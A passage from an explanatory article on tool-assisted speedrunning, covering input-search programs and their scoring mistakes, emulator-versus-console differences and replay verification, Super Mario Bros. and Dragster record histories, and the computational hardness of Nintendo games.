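Many failures come from the score that guides the search. In a contest to get the most points in five minutes of *Pac-Man Championship Edition*, JaffarPlus finished last. Its rules favored immediate points, so it chased ghosts and neglected the pellets, which are worth less. But eating pellets early speeds up the game, brings more valuable fruit and produces more of the special pellets that let Pac-Man eat ghosts. The program's author changed the rules to give extra credit for pellets and fruit, then ran it for 30 days on a 192-core processor. After about 9 trillion rerecords, it passed 750,000 points. WarHippy, another contestant, noticed that the program had played badly from about 3:17 onwards and reworked much of the route by hand, partly with a different contestant's strategies. This raised the score to 772,900.

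A similar mistake in *Arkanoid*, a game about breaking blocks with a ball, was harder to spot. JaffarPlus cleared the blocks in round 23 more than a second faster than an earlier program had, but finished the round slightly later because the next round can't start until the game has added all new points to the displayed score. The game adds 10 points per frame until the tens digit of the waiting points is zero, then 100 per frame. A backlog of 250 points therefore takes 5 + 2 = 7 frames, while 300 points take only 3. JaffarPlus broke many blocks in a burst near the end and built up a backlog of 33,040 points, which takes 334 frames. The earlier program's largest backlog was 13,010 points, or 131 frames. JaffarPlus's rules didn't include the backlog, so it always rated a position with fewer blocks left as better.

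The earlier *Arkanoid* program had a different fault. It abandoned every attempt in which the player lost a ball, so it could not have found the JaffarPlus solution to round 32, in which the player loses one.

A badly chosen hash can make a program discard a good state as a duplicate. Six of the Atari games use a paddle controller, a knob whose position isn't stored in the console's memory. If a program calculates the hash from memory alone, two moments in *Breakout* can have the same hash even though the player can reach the ball in only one of them. The program keeps whichever it finds first. Leaving out the current random number causes the same kind of error, because random events will soon differ between the two states. If the hash included everything, even the frame number, the program would fail to recognize real duplicates.

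Different states can also get the same hash by chance. With a 64-bit hash and a billion states, the probability that at least one pair shares a hash is about 3%. This probability grows with the square of the number of states, so a search that remembered hundreds of billions of them would almost certainly treat some different states as the same. Losing a few states at random rarely matters in practice, but it rules out a strict proof that the result is optimal.

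A search can also miss a trick because the setup takes too long. Yliluoma's program stopped after 50 frames and Bobo the King's example after 90, so neither could find a trick with a longer setup. The speed that takes Mario to a parallel universe in *Super Mario 64* needs 12 hours of preparation, or about 1.3 million frames at that game's 30 frames per second. Beam search has no fixed frame limit, but its score can also rule out long setups. With four possible inputs per frame and no duplicate states, a store of a million states is full after ten frames, and from then on the program discards three out of every four new states. If a setup begins with Mario running away from the goal, and the score measures his distance to it, the program will probably discard every state in the setup before the trick can work. Changing the score to reward the setup can fix this, but only if someone already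 knows about the setup.

For these reasons, a long search that finds nothing better is weak evidence that nothing better exists. HATETRIS, for example, is a version of *Tetris* with no randomness that always gives the player the worst possible piece. *Losing the World Record in HATETRIS* describes how players who had explored the game carefully by computer reached a record of 86 points and thought the maximum was about a dozen points higher. The record then rose to 289 in three weeks.

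Finally, a search program finds inputs that work in its own emulator, even if they work only because of the emulator's mistakes. *eien86's NES Tennis in 11:16.00* describes inputs that made the computer opponent miss in QuickNES but not in BizHawk. Four bytes of memory differed between the two emulators, probably because the game updates a random number according to the exact timing of the console's chips. The opponent made the same mistakes in BizHawk only after eien86 copied memory from QuickNES into it at the moment of the serve.

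In the NES version of *Prince of Persia*, the program found inputs that ended entire levels early, and the resulting run took 44,599 frames. The trick in the first level depended on the QuickNES emulator ignoring an instruction that stops a real NES processor. After the run's author corrected the emulator and repeated the search, the new run took 55,293 frames, still 3,366 fewer than the best run before the program was used.

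## Replays on real consoles as a test of the emulator

The trick that JaffarPlus found in *Prince of Persia* worked only in the emulator, which behaves slightly differently from the real console. Most such differences don't help anyone finish sooner, but over billions of attempts a program may well find one that does, and its score can't distinguish that from a real glitch. People working by hand can also mistake an emulator difference for a real glitch.

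Console verification plays a run's inputs back on the original hardware. Its main purpose, according to TASVideos, is to check that a run made in an emulator works on the machine it was meant for. TASBot's *Replay devices* counts a run as verified if it finishes without desyncing.

### How a replay device works

A replay device plugs into the console's controller port in place of the controller. An NES controller holds eight bits, one for each button. To read them, the game sends a pulse on the "latch" wire, which makes the controller record which buttons are down. The game reads the first bit from the data wire, then sends a pulse on the "clock" wire to bring up each following bit, usually until it has all eight. This exchange is called a poll. When the replay device receives the latch pulse, it takes the next entry from its list of inputs and puts those bits on the data wire.

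Most devices keep their place in the list by counting polls, but an emulator's input file has one entry per frame, and the number of polls often differs from the number of frames. Many games skip the poll on a lag frame, when the game hasn't finished its earlier work, so the console never uses that frame's entry. Other games poll several times in one frame. Before a replay, someone therefore plays the file in the emulator while a script writes out the inputs in the form the device needs.

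TASVideos' older guide describes two further corrections for the NES. If the list has only one entry per frame, the device can give the same answer to every poll for about 8 milliseconds after the first. The device also ignores any clock pulse within about 4 microseconds of the last, because a fault in the console sometimes sends an extra pulse while it plays sampled sound, which would shift the buttons by one place.

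### Why a sound run can fail on a console

Lag is a common cause of failure, especially on the Nintendo 64. Most of that console's games poll the controller on every video frame, even while they are still preparing the next picture. If a busy scene causes two lag frames in the emulator but three on the console, the extra poll on the console uses up an input, and every later input arrives a frame early. *Super Mario 64* polls only once each time it updates the game, however long the update takes, so extra lag doesn't use up any inputs. TASVideos' older guide lists only two other Nintendo 64 games as known to replay correctly on the console, *Mario Kart 64* and *Mortal Kombat 3*.

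The contents of memory at power-on can also differ. One contributor to the console verification thread at TASVideos planned a cartridge that would fill the NES's memory with the emulator's starting values before the game ran, and expected this to make at least *Final Fantasy* work. The contributor acknowledged that this wouldn't strictly verify a run from power-on, but it would show that no other emulation error was making the run fail.

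Setting the memory still doesn't make two starts identical. The NES processor alternates between cycles on which its sound and graphics units can read memory and cycles on which they can write. The console starts randomly on either kind, according to NESdev Wiki's *DMA*. This can shift later events by about a cycle, which doesn't matter in most games but might break a glitch that depends on exact timing.

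Some replays fail for reasons unrelated to the game or the emulator. At live events, electrical interference from crossed wires has ruined replays of runs that otherwise worked.

A successful replay is strong evidence that a trick works on the console, because the replay device connects only to the controller port. If the credits appear, those inputs can finish the game on that console without relying on an emulator error, though they may not work every time. A failed replay is much weaker evidence against the trick, since lag, memory, timing or a loose wire could have caused the failure. To show that a trick works only in the emulator, someone has to find the first difference between emulator and console and trace it to the trick itself.

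Tracing the difference can also improve the emulator. Alyosha, an emulator programmer, describes an NES run at TASVideos in which the game checked the state of the sound hardware exactly when a counter reached zero. Alyosha's emulator produced the wrong result in that one case. After he corrected the error and adjusted the timing of an interrupt, the run worked on the console.

People disagree about how much they may change a run to make it play back on a console. In a discussion at TASVideos, one poster accepted changes that make up for an emulator's faults but not changes that make the play look different or alter the in-game result. The poster suggested calling runs with the latter changes "console-adapted". Another proposed separate categories for runs that work unchanged and runs that need minor changes.

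### The speed of old SNES consoles

The SNES has a separate sound processor with its own clock. When a game waits for that processor, a small difference in speed can decide whether the wait ends before or after the next frame begins. In one Mario run discussed at TASVideos, changing the emulated sound clock from 32,040 to 32,045 hertz altered what happened about 25 minutes in. The person who posted about the run got it to play back correctly in the emulator, but it still failed on a console.

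In early 2025 Cecil's TASBot team asked SNES owners to measure their consoles. Nintendo Wire (2025) reports that the 143 responses averaged 32,076 hertz. A typical console sped up by only 8 hertz as it warmed up, but the warm consoles differed from one another by as much as 217 hertz, ranging from 31,965 to 32,182.

Nintendo's documentation gives 32,000 hertz, which is about 0.24% below the average. Cecil said in 404 Media's *Super Nintendo Hardware Is Running Faster as It Ages* that these responses and older figures posted online suggest the consoles are getting faster with age, but wanted more data before drawing a final conclusion. *Consoles can go faster too*, an article at Speedrun.com, argues that there are too few reliable old measurements to establish a trend. The speeds may have varied this much from the start. The objection seems right, because measuring many consoles once can't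 show how any of them has changed. That would take early and late measurements of the same machines.

The effect is small. PC Gamer's *Super Nintendo consoles appear to be running ever so slightly faster* cites an emulated comparison of 31,900 and 32,200 hertz, a wider range than the team found. The difference came to 7.8 milliseconds, less than half a frame, and Cecil doesn't expect it to matter to live players. It could affect a replay, though. If a wait can end at any point within a frame, a shift of that size would push it past the frame's end almost half the time, and later inputs might then arrive at the wrong moment. No single clock setting in an emulator can match all 143 consoles.

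### From a school project to TASBot

According to Linux Journal, the idea of playing a TAS on a real console came up in 2006. In 2009 a TASVideos user called true started building a device for the NES, and a hacker called Jaku worked on one independently. The first publicly announced device, at least according to TASVideos' older guide, was NESBot, in about 2011. It was built by micro500, who describes in *Console Verification Thread* how he or she played the *Super Mario Bros.* record on a real NES with an Arduino, a cheap programmable circuit board, as a school project.

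In 2013, true finished a replay device for both the NES and the SNES. TASBot, the robot mascot that may hold the replay board, was originally a model of Nintendo's toy robot R.O.B. It made its first appearance, with true's device, in January 2014 at Awesome Games Done Quick, a charity speedrunning marathon where micro500's separate device played *Super Mario 64*. At that event the team also used a glitch in *Super Mario World* to run *Pong* and *Snake* inside the game, entirely through the controller ports.

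Early replay devices were mostly one-off projects. In 2019, Ownasaurus began work on the TAStm32, which supports five consoles and was the first device that its maker sold and several people used regularly. Formats for the input lists were also improvised until 2025, when ViGreyTech and Bigbass published a common one, TASD, which also stores details such as when to reset the console.

### What TASVideos requires

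TASVideos doesn't require console verification. Under its rules, gameplay should match the console as closely as possible, and authors may not use glitches known to come from emulation errors. A slower run that avoids such a glitch will replace a published run that uses it. An author may choose the starting contents of memory only if someone has proved that a real console can start that way. The rules that applied until November 2021 explained that runs are supposed to show what someone could in theory do on a real console. Those rules also advised authors who suspected an emulation bug to try the trick on a console or in a more accurate emulator.

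TASVideos sets separate conditions for new emulators. Loading the same savestate ten times must give the same result each time, and the computer's own clock must not affect the game. Movement and random numbers should be close to the original. However, the site accepts extra or missing lag and different loading times, because it doesn't consider them part of gameplay. It also treats zeros as a normal default for start-up values that determine random numbers. Lag and start-up memory are two of the main reasons replays fail, so a run can satisfy every TASVideos rule and still not work on a console.

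### A platform that rises only on the Wii

Nintendo sold *Super Mario 64* for the Wii through its Virtual Console service, which runs the game in an emulator. The level Bowser in the Fire Sea has platforms that normally bob up and down in lava around a fixed height. On 10 May 2018, a player known as Andru! found that these platforms had risen after the Wii had been on overnight.

Ukikipedia's *Wii VC Round-to-Zero* traces this to one line of the game's code. On every frame, the game calculates a platform's new height as

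y′ = y − 0.58 × sin(t)

where t moves through a full cycle every 256 frames. The game stores y as a single-precision number, but the programmers wrote 0.58 in a way that makes the calculation use double precision. The console therefore has to shorten the result before storing it. A Nintendo 64 rounds to the nearest number it can store. The Virtual Console simply drops the extra digits, which always moves the result towards zero. The lowest platforms start at a height of −3,065, so for them, towards zero means up.

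At that height, the numbers the game can store are 1/4,096 of a unit apart. Take two frames half a cycle apart. On one of them the platform should move down by some distance, and on the other it should move up by the same distance. Rounding to the nearest number makes the two steps cancel. Rounding up both times leaves the platform one gap, or 1/4,096 of a unit, too high. A cycle has 128 such pairs of frames, but in one pair the sine is zero and nothing moves, so the platform gains 127 gaps per cycle. The game runs at 30 frames per second, or 108,000 per hour, which gives

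127/4,096 × 108,000/256 ≈ 13.08 units per hour

Above −2,048 the gaps are half as wide, so the platform rises half as fast. It slows down again at −1,024, −512 and so on, and stops near zero.

This was useful to players who try to finish the game without the A button, which makes Mario jump. In this level he normally has to climb a pole, and he can't let go of it without pressing A. A high enough platform lets him skip the pole. Waiting for the platform to get that high would take about eight days, but players shortened the wait to about three with a trick that preserves the upward speed Mario gets from touching lava. Emilia Blue first did this live on a Wii on 20 June 2018.

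A bug report from that time, Dolphin's *Rounding differences in SM64 (VC) (JIT bug)*, explains that the platforms rose on a real Wii but not in Dolphin, so nobody could make a TAS of the trick there. Dolphin did not reproduce the Virtual Console emulator's rounding error. Its programmers fixed this later in 2018. Six days after Emilia Blue's success, pannenkoek2012 made a TAS of the level with a Nintendo 64 emulator altered to round like the Wii.

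In May 2024, Marbler used the rising platform in the first complete playthrough without the A button. According to Automaton's *Super Mario 64 was just beaten without pressing the A button*, Marbler started on 18 May, collected 49 stars in about four hours and then waited about 78 hours in Bowser in the Fire Sea. Marbler told Kotaku, in an interview that Gizmodo Australia also published, that the wait was six hours before touching the lava and 72 hours after. At 13.08 units per hour, a platform rises about 1,020 units in 78 hours, almost exactly to the height where it starts to slow down. The run ended on 21 May after 86 hours, 48 minutes and 30 seconds. Near the end, the run still depended on an enemy throwing Mario in a suitable direction, though Marbler had raised the odds of that from 1 in 32 to 18 in 32.

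Players often work out a difficult run with tools before anyone tries it live. Marbler explained that this run had no TAS because the *Super Mario 64* community accepts a TAS only if it can play back on a console, and the Virtual Console has so many problems that this is nearly impossible for anything but very short runs. This is the community's own standard, and TASVideos allows Virtual Console games. The platform does rise on a real Wii, but the rule excludes a full-length run that nobody can replay there. On the original Nintendo 64, where the platform doesn't rise, the best players still needed one press of A.

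Small errors like this can also reveal which machine produced a video. In 2018 Guinness World Records removed Billy Mitchell's *Donkey Kong* records after investigators found details in his videos that MAME, an arcade emulator, would produce but the original hardware wouldn't. Mitchell denied cheating, and Guinness restored the records in 2020. Such details don't show how the player reached the score.

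### Finishing *Super Mario Bros. 3* in 216 milliseconds

An inaccurate emulator can also fail to reproduce glitches that work on the console. OnehundredthCoin's run of *Super Mario Bros. 3*, the shortest described at TASVideos, lasts 13 frames, or 216 milliseconds. An emulator that accepts only one input per frame can't play it back.

The run indirectly exploits the fault that causes extra clock pulses. As NESdev explains, if the NES fetches a piece of sampled sound while the game is reading the controller, the reading can be wrong, so games that use samples normally read the controller more than once. *Super Mario Bros. 3* keeps reading until two readings in a row agree. Two readings are usually enough, and the fault should never make more than four necessary. But if the buttons change before every reading, the game never gets two matching readings in a row. An extra reading takes 124 microseconds,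 according to notes at TASVideos for an earlier run, so the buttons have to change about 8,000 times per second.

OnehundredthCoin's run does nothing for ten frames while the title screen loads. On the next frame, it presses and releases A so fast that the game polls the controllers 104 times. The game is still stuck in this polling loop when the console is drawing near the bottom of the screen, where an interrupt switches the processor to another routine. That routine needs a part of the program that isn't loaded, so the processor runs the wrong instructions and ends up at address 1 in the console's memory. It then runs whatever is stored there as a program.

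That part of memory includes the current state of the buttons. Each combination of buttons makes one byte, which the processor can run as an instruction. Holding A, Select, Up and Left, for example, gives the hexadecimal number AA, the instruction to copy a value from one register to another. Two more frames of such inputs are enough to send the game to its ending. OnehundredthCoin used a Japanese version of the game because the routine that prepares the ending is at a more convenient address there, which helped save six frames over the previous 19-frame run.

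All of this depended on SubNESHawk, an emulation mode that Alyosha wrote to allow a new input at every poll. Playing the run on a console also requires turning off the 8-millisecond correction described above, because a device that repeated its first answer would immediately give the game two matching readings. Bigbass verified the 13-frame run on a console.

The run exploits a loop that the programmers wrote to work around a hardware fault, and replays have confirmed that the exploit works on real consoles. TASBot showed an early version at a marathon in 2016, but that version got stuck after the scene with the princess and never reached the proper ending. A later version, lasting 0.78 seconds, finished the game. It crashed on its first console attempt and played perfectly on the second. The TASVideos judge called the replay inconsistent but accepted it as proof that the glitch was in the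 game and not in the emulator.

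## Record histories and calculated minimum times

A successful console replay proves that a run's time is possible, but it doesn't show whether a faster run exists. Players often answer that question by quoting a game's "theoretical minimum", but they use the phrase for three different numbers.

### Three meanings of "theoretical minimum"

"Calculated minimum time" most often means the time of the best TAS so far. Replaying the run is enough to confirm this time, but the true minimum may be lower.

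Players also add up the best time anyone has achieved in each part of a game. This sum of best segments is reliable only if a single run can combine them. If the fastest first level leaves the hero without a weapon that the fastest second level needs, no run can include both. A run can also beat the sum, as eien86's computer-searched run of *Prince of Persia* did.

A proved lower bound is a time that no allowed sequence of inputs can beat. If L is such a bound, U is the time of the best TAS and T* is the true minimum, then

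L ≤ T* ≤ U

and the minimum is certain only when L and U are equal. The proof has to cover every allowed input and every state in which the game can start. ZackAttack (2017), in a discussion of the Atari game *Dragster*, pointed out that showing a time to be possible is much easier than showing it to be impossible, because someone arguing for impossibility may have overlooked an exploit.

### The *Super Mario Bros.* record

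Live players of *Super Mario Bros.* compare their runs with a 4:54.265 TAS that Maru370 made in 2019 under the rules for live play. The clock starts when the player gains control of Mario and stops when he touches the axe at the end of level 8-4. By using warp zones, players complete only eight of the game's 32 levels.

In the first seven of these, the 21-frame rule applies, which players compare to a bus that leaves every 21 frames. A live run's distance from the TAS, in frames, is therefore

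21m + d

where m is the number of buses missed in the first seven levels and d is the number of frames lost in 8-4. Suppose a player finishes level 1-1 five frames later than the TAS but catches the same bus, misses the bus in 4-1 by one frame, and loses six frames in 8-4. The total loss is 21 + 6 = 27 frames, or 0.45 seconds. The five frames in 1-1 cost nothing, and the one frame in 4-1 costs 21.

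| Date | Player | Time | Frames behind 4:54.265 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 December 2010 | andrewg | 4:59.690 | 326 |
| 25 June 2014 | Blubbler | 4:57.693 | 206 |
| 6 October 2016 | darbian | 4:56.878 | 157 |
| 25 September 2018 | Kosmic | 4:55.913 | 99 |
| 7 April 2021 | Niftski | 4:54.948 | 41 |
| 6 September 2023 | Niftski | 4:54.631 | 22 |
| 18 December 2025 | averge11 | 4:54.415 | 9 |
| 2 June 2026 | LeKukie | 4:54.365 | 6 |
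| 13 August 2026 | Niftski | 4:54.332 | 4 |
| 31 October 2026 | Niftski | 4:54.299 | 2 |

Predictions about the *Super Mario Bros.* record have been too pessimistic. In April 2016 darbian achieved 4:57.260, which met darbian's own definition of a "perfect" run with the tricks that people could then do live. The flagpole glitch became practical a few months later, and the record has since fallen by almost three seconds. Kotaku's *Speedrunner Achieves 'Impossible' Super Mario Bros. Record Time*, from September 2018, called a time of 4:54 "highly unlikely", but Niftski achieved it two and a half years later.

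Niftski's 2021 run was 41 frames slower than the TAS. No live record had yet matched the TAS in level 4-2, so the run missed at least one bus there. Missing two would have lost 42 frames, so it missed only one, losing 21 frames in 4-2 and the other 20 in 8-4. In 2018 HappyLee had suggested a faster way through 4-2, now called "Lightning 4-2", but players thought it too difficult for live runs. Niftski's September 2023 record used a version of it and caught every bus that the TAS catches. Since then, players have only been able to save time in 8-4.

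Niftski's August 2022 record of 4:54.798 was 32 frames behind the TAS, with 21 lost in 4-2 and 11 in 8-4. The 2023 run lost no frames in the first seven levels but 22 in 8-4. Combining the first seven levels of the 2023 run with 8-4 from the 2022 run gives a sum of best segments of 4:54.448, 11 frames behind the TAS. Niftski reached exactly this time on 23 October 2025, and averge11 beat it by two frames in December. Segments from different runs fit together unusually well in this game because a player who catches the same buses as an earlier run also gets the same random numbers.

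Niftski set the current record during a Halloween stream. According to GamesRadar+'s *Super Mario Bros speedrunner accidentally sets a world record*, supporters had donated $1,000 for Niftski to do a Mario impression for the whole stream, and Niftski thought the impression had helped with nerves.

### Pressing left and right together

HappyLee's TAS from January 2011 takes 4:54.032, 14 frames less than the target. TASVideos lists it as 4:57.31 because the site counts from when the console is turned on. Players keep this run separate because it presses left and right at once on some frames, which the rules for live play forbid even on a keyboard.

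Pressing left and right together disrupts the game's movement code in useful ways. *HappyLee & Asumeh's Arcade Vs. Super Mario Bros. in 10:00.648* (HappyLee and Asumeh, 2026) reports that the arcade version treats this input as right alone, so tricks called vine warps and moonwalks are impossible, and Mario needs a different method to get up to speed.

Allowing more inputs can lower the minimum time but never raise it. All button combinations were allowed in the 2011 run, but only those possible on a normal controller were allowed in Maru370's. The live record is 16 frames slower than the 2011 run and two frames slower than Maru370's, and a live player could close only the two-frame gap.

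### Is 4:54.265 the minimum?

Live times are approaching 4:54.265 because players are copying the run that set it. Their progress shows that people can perform that run's tricks, but it is not evidence about whether a much faster, undiscovered route exists.

The history of the TAS is better evidence. Maru370 saved one frame over the previous best run under these rules, and seven years later nobody has saved another. However, the 21-frame rule can hide progress. In HappyLee's 2010 run, the fastest way through 4-2 missed an earlier cutoff by only two frames, so a small improvement in such a level could save 21 frames at once.

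Records for less-studied versions of the game still improve by large margins. HappyLee and Asumeh's arcade run from October 2026 is over 60 frames faster than one from 2025. The biggest improvement is in level 6-1, where Mario bounces off a flying turtle into the ground and performs a version of the flagpole glitch that saves 63 frames. The same month, *Arcade Vs. Super Mario Bros. "warpless"* (CyanBeast1, TomasPlays and colleagues, 2026) took 2.7 seconds off a run that was about two months old. By comparison, the main category looks close to its limit, though this judgment is based on how hard people have searched.

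Forty years of searching had missed a serious fault in the original game. Time Extension's *It's A Glitch That Makes Anything Possible* (2026) reports that the Japanese sequel, *The Lost Levels*, crashed during play in a castle level. Kosmic and a team of researchers investigated the crash and wondered whether the original had the same weakness. According to the notes to their run at TASVideos, its author had been confident that it didn't, but thought it was a good time to check. They found a way to execute arbitrary code.

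The glitch works on the version of the game for the Famicom Disk System, a Japanese disk drive for the console. In that version's glitched "minus world", the game reads some of its own program code as a list of enemies. According to HotHardware's *New Super Mario Bros Ace Trick Discovered After 40 Years*, the player first has to finish the game once, which replaces the Goombas with enemies that move in a more useful direction. The player then has to crash the game twice by making it load too many objects. After that, the height of a squid that follows Mario influences what the console runs.

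The shortest route to the ending with the glitch takes 5 minutes 15 seconds, about 21 seconds longer than the normal record, so the glitch's discovery changed no live or tool-assisted record. Kotaku expects even a faster version to get a separate category. In that case, 4:54.265 would remain the target only because the rules excluded the glitch.

### What a flattening curve can show

Sevilla tried to describe the progress of records statistically in *Analysis of World Records in Speedrunning* (2021), using 1,462 runs in 22 categories of 15 games. Most of the records showed diminishing returns. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, then looked at how the size of an improvement depends on the number of earlier records. They used 25 categories from speedrun.com, the main site for live records, and found that the improvements follow a power law.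 In its simplest form, this is

r = C / nᵅ

where r is the fraction by which the nth improvement lowers the record, and C and α are constants. Each doubling of n divides the expected improvement by the same number, 2ᵅ. Erdil and Sevilla's model allows for differences between games but assumes that those differences follow a common distribution. A forecast for a game with few records can therefore draw on what happened in other games.

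They tested the model against a forecast of no improvement over a period such as one month. This forecast is hard to beat because a mature record often stands for months. The model had smaller squared errors on data it hadn't used, and such a large advantage would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 10⁻⁵). The result supports the general pattern across games but doesn't identify the minimum time for any one of them.

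The minimum is hard to estimate from such a curve because a slight error in α can greatly change the prediction, even though the curve looks nearly flat by the 50th record for any of the values below. In an invented example, a record starts at 300 seconds and C = 0.01. If α is 1.5, the 50th improvement saves less than 0.01 seconds, and all later improvements together save about 0.8 seconds. If α is 1.1, the 50th improvement saves about 0.04 seconds, but the later ones would eventually save about 19 seconds. If α is 1 or less, the predicted time keeps falling toward zero.

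Real games also eventually stop following the formula, because no improvement can be smaller than one frame. The *Super Mario Bros.* record has improved eight times since September 2023, by 4, 3, 2, 2, 2, 3, 2 and 2 frames. The improvements have barely shrunk, although the only known route leaves just two more frames to save.

Another objection, from a reader of Sevilla's study, is that live records depend on how well people can perform tricks as well as on discovering them, and that each new trick makes a run harder to complete. The reader argued for using TAS records to measure discovery alone. The eight improvements since 2023 support this argument. All of them came from playing 8-4 better, so they reflect the players' skill and provide almost no information about undiscovered tricks.

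A flattening curve can help forecast the next few records if people keep playing in the same way, but it can't rule out a new method like the ones that transformed the HATETRIS record.

### *Dragster* and the 5.51-second record

Players could calculate the minimum time for *Dragster*, an Atari 2600 game that Activision released in 1980, instead of estimating it from a curve. The game is a short drag race in which the player controls the gas and changes gear. Todd Rogers claimed a time of 5.51 seconds in 1982, and the scorekeeping organisation Twin Galaxies still listed it as the record in 2017. Kotaku reported that year that five players shared the next best time, 5.61 seconds.

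Eric Koziel, a speedrunner known as Omnigamer, took the program apart and rebuilt its arithmetic in a spreadsheet. The game updates each car 30 times per second. Omnigamer (2017), in *Dragster Simulator*, gives the rules for each update, which are roughly as follows:

- The car's current speed is added to its distance. The race ends at a distance of 97 × 256 = 24,832.
- The tachometer, which shows how fast the engine is turning, rises by 1 if the player is pressing the gas and falls by 1 otherwise. In first gear this happens on every update, but in third gear only on every fourth. The engine blows up at 32.
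- The tachometer reading and the gear determine a speed limit, which approximately doubles with each higher gear. If the car is below the limit, its speed rises by 2. If it is above the limit, its speed falls by 1.
- Changing gear keeps the speed constant for one update and moves the tachometer by 3, up or down depending on the gas.

These rules make it possible to prove a simple lower bound by hand. The car starts at rest and gains at most 2 units of speed per update, so after n updates its distance is at most

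0 + 2 + 4 + … + 2(n − 1) = n(n − 1)

For n = 158 this is 24,806, just short of the finish, so no car can finish in fewer than 159 updates, or about 5.3 seconds. This proof is valid but doesn't rule out a time of 5.51. Including the unavoidable pauses for gear changes gives a better estimate. In a TASVideos thread, Alyosha calculated that a car with no other slowdowns would finish in 5.54 seconds, which was also the best time in a simulation by Activision. Finding out whether a player can avoid every other slowdown requires a search over controller inputs.

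Two buttons over the 167 updates of a 5.57-second race give 4¹⁶⁷ sequences, or about 10¹⁰⁰, but a program can skip most of them. If two cars have the same speed, gear, tachometer reading and clutch position on the same update, the same inputs will affect them in the same way from then on, so the program can discard the one that is behind. With 256 speeds, four gears, 32 tachometer readings and two clutch positions, it never has to keep more than 65,536 cars for each starting position of the game's frame counter. Unlike beam search, this method never discards a car that could turn out to be the best. DirtyHairy and Jentzsch (2017) discussed several ways to search the game, and Jentzsch suggested ignoring any attempt that was significantly behind in both distance and a combination of speed and gear. This rule of thumb is faster but doesn't guarantee the best result.

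At least two programs have done a full search. One, described in *What happens if a modern constraint satisfaction and optimization program decides to play*, uses MiniZinc, a language for stating a problem as a set of conditions. A solver looks for values that satisfy all of them, and when it finds a contradiction, it can reject huge numbers of combinations at once. The search covered every sequence of inputs along with every starting tachometer reading and counter position. After about seven minutes, the solver had found a race of 5.57 seconds and established that no faster race is possible under the rules.

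MrWint, a TAS author, wrote the other program after independently disassembling the game's roughly 800 instructions. The notes to the resulting run at TASVideos list the best time for every starting position. A player can reach 5.57 only if the tachometer starts at 4 or higher, and two of the eight possible counter settings rule it out. Omnigamer had concluded that restarting the game clears its memory completely, but MrWint found that the tachometer reading survives, which allows more starting positions than the spreadsheet did. None of them made the race faster, but a faster one would have disproved the calculated minimum even though the arithmetic was correct.

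### The defence of the record

Rogers said he achieved the 5.51 by engaging the clutch during the countdown, so that he was already in second gear when the race began. The MiniZinc program found that a car starting in second gear could finish in 5.51 seconds, but Omnigamer found no way to change gear during the countdown. Rogers also objected that the simulation covered only one pattern of gear changes, when there were "like nine ways to shift". The searches covered every pattern, though his objection might be a fair criticism of a single TAS.

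David Crane, who designed the game, defended the record to Kotaku. He said that Activision had required a photograph of the screen, and that a cheat wouldn't have known to claim exactly 5.51, one tick of the game's clock below the company's simulated best. He argued that if the mathematics contradicted the evidence from 1982, people should question the mathematics. If he is right, Activision's own simulation must also have been wrong, since Rogers's time beat it.

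In *Questions Abound Regarding Todd Rogers' Dragster Record*, Stilphen replies that Crane never said he had personally seen the race or the photograph. The exact number is weak evidence, because a guidebook had pointed out that every time in *Dragster* ends in 1, 4 or 7, and anyone who knew that 5.57 was possible could count down to 5.54 and 5.51. Activision's newsletter had also credited two other players with 5.51, and Rogers said that the company later disqualified them, so its checks were evidently imperfect.

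In 2017 Rogers took part in a test on a real Atari, using equipment built by the engineer Ben Heck that could press the buttons on exact frames. The fastest time they reached was 5.57. Twin Galaxies removed all of Rogers's scores in January 2018, and Guinness World Records, which had relied on its advice, dropped the record too. NHRA's *Long-standing 'Dragster' video game Guinness world record invalidated* quotes the ruling that times below 5.57 are impossible "under standard and normal play conditions". The qualification matters because Koziel had acknowledged that a faulty console might produce a 5.51, which no search of the game's rules can exclude. Crane still supports Rogers, according to Retronauts' *The end of 5.51, and a remembrance of verifications past*. The encyclopedia article *Dragster (video game)* notes that several live players have now reached 5.57, so the best human time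 equals the calculated minimum.

This proof, like the search through every possible *Diablo* dungeon, depends on an accurate model of the game. Two people read the program separately and arrived at the same rules, so a mistake is unlikely. *How fast can't games be completed?* proposes removing most of the remaining doubt with a formal proof. A programmer would define exactly how the Atari's processor and memory work, state a condition that must hold at each point in the program, and have a computer check that every instruction preserves these conditions. The condition at the finish line would be that the timer shows at least 5.57. The proof would still assume that the definition of the Atari was correct.

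The same proposal names *Super Mario Bros.* as a more ambitious target. A program searching that game couldn't keep only the Mario who is furthest ahead, because enemies, random numbers and the 21-frame rule can all make it better to arrive later. It would have to keep far more states, and any proof would have to account for all of them.

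## What proofs of computational hardness say about input search

An NES has 2 kilobytes of main memory, or 16,384 bits, so that memory alone can hold 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ different states, about 10⁴⁹³². A TAS author is looking for a shortest path through a finite set of states. The fastest run never visits the same state twice, because the author could cut out everything between the two visits, so it can't have more frames than there are states. Breadth-first search would eventually find it, but no computer could store more than a minute fraction of the states. *Dragster* was searchable only because its race depends on a handful of small numbers.

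Theorists have proved that several Nintendo games are computationally hard to search. The proofs cover levels that anyone could build from a game's parts, not the finite map of the game as sold.

### Why the proofs need levels of any size

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger. A fixed game doesn't get larger, and a program that just prints its fastest input file would solve it instantly, even though nobody knows which file that is. Theorists therefore keep a game's rules but allow levels of any size, and they usually ask only whether the player can get from the start to the goal.

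A method counts as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the level's size n, such as n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. The class P contains the problems that an efficient method can solve, and NP contains those for which an efficient method can check a proposed solution. For a level, the proposed solution is an input file, and checking it means replaying it, which is quick if the file isn't too long. Whether P and NP are different is an open question, known as P versus NP.

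Three more terms describe the results for games:

- A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for everything in NP.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these, and they are at least as hard as anything in NP.
- A problem is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case, even with unlimited time and memory.

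### A level that encodes a logical formula

Aloupis, Demaine and colleagues (2012), in *Classic Nintendo Games are (Computationally) Hard*, proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether Mario can reach the goal in a generalized level of *Super Mario Bros.* They proved the same for games in the *Donkey Kong Country*, *Zelda*, *Metroid* and *Pokémon* series. Their method is a reduction, a recipe that turns any example of a known hard problem into a level. The known problem here is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a formula like this one true:

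(x or y or z) and (not x or y or not z) and (not x or not y or z)

Each bracket is a clause, and at least one of its three parts has to be true. The level for this formula works as follows:

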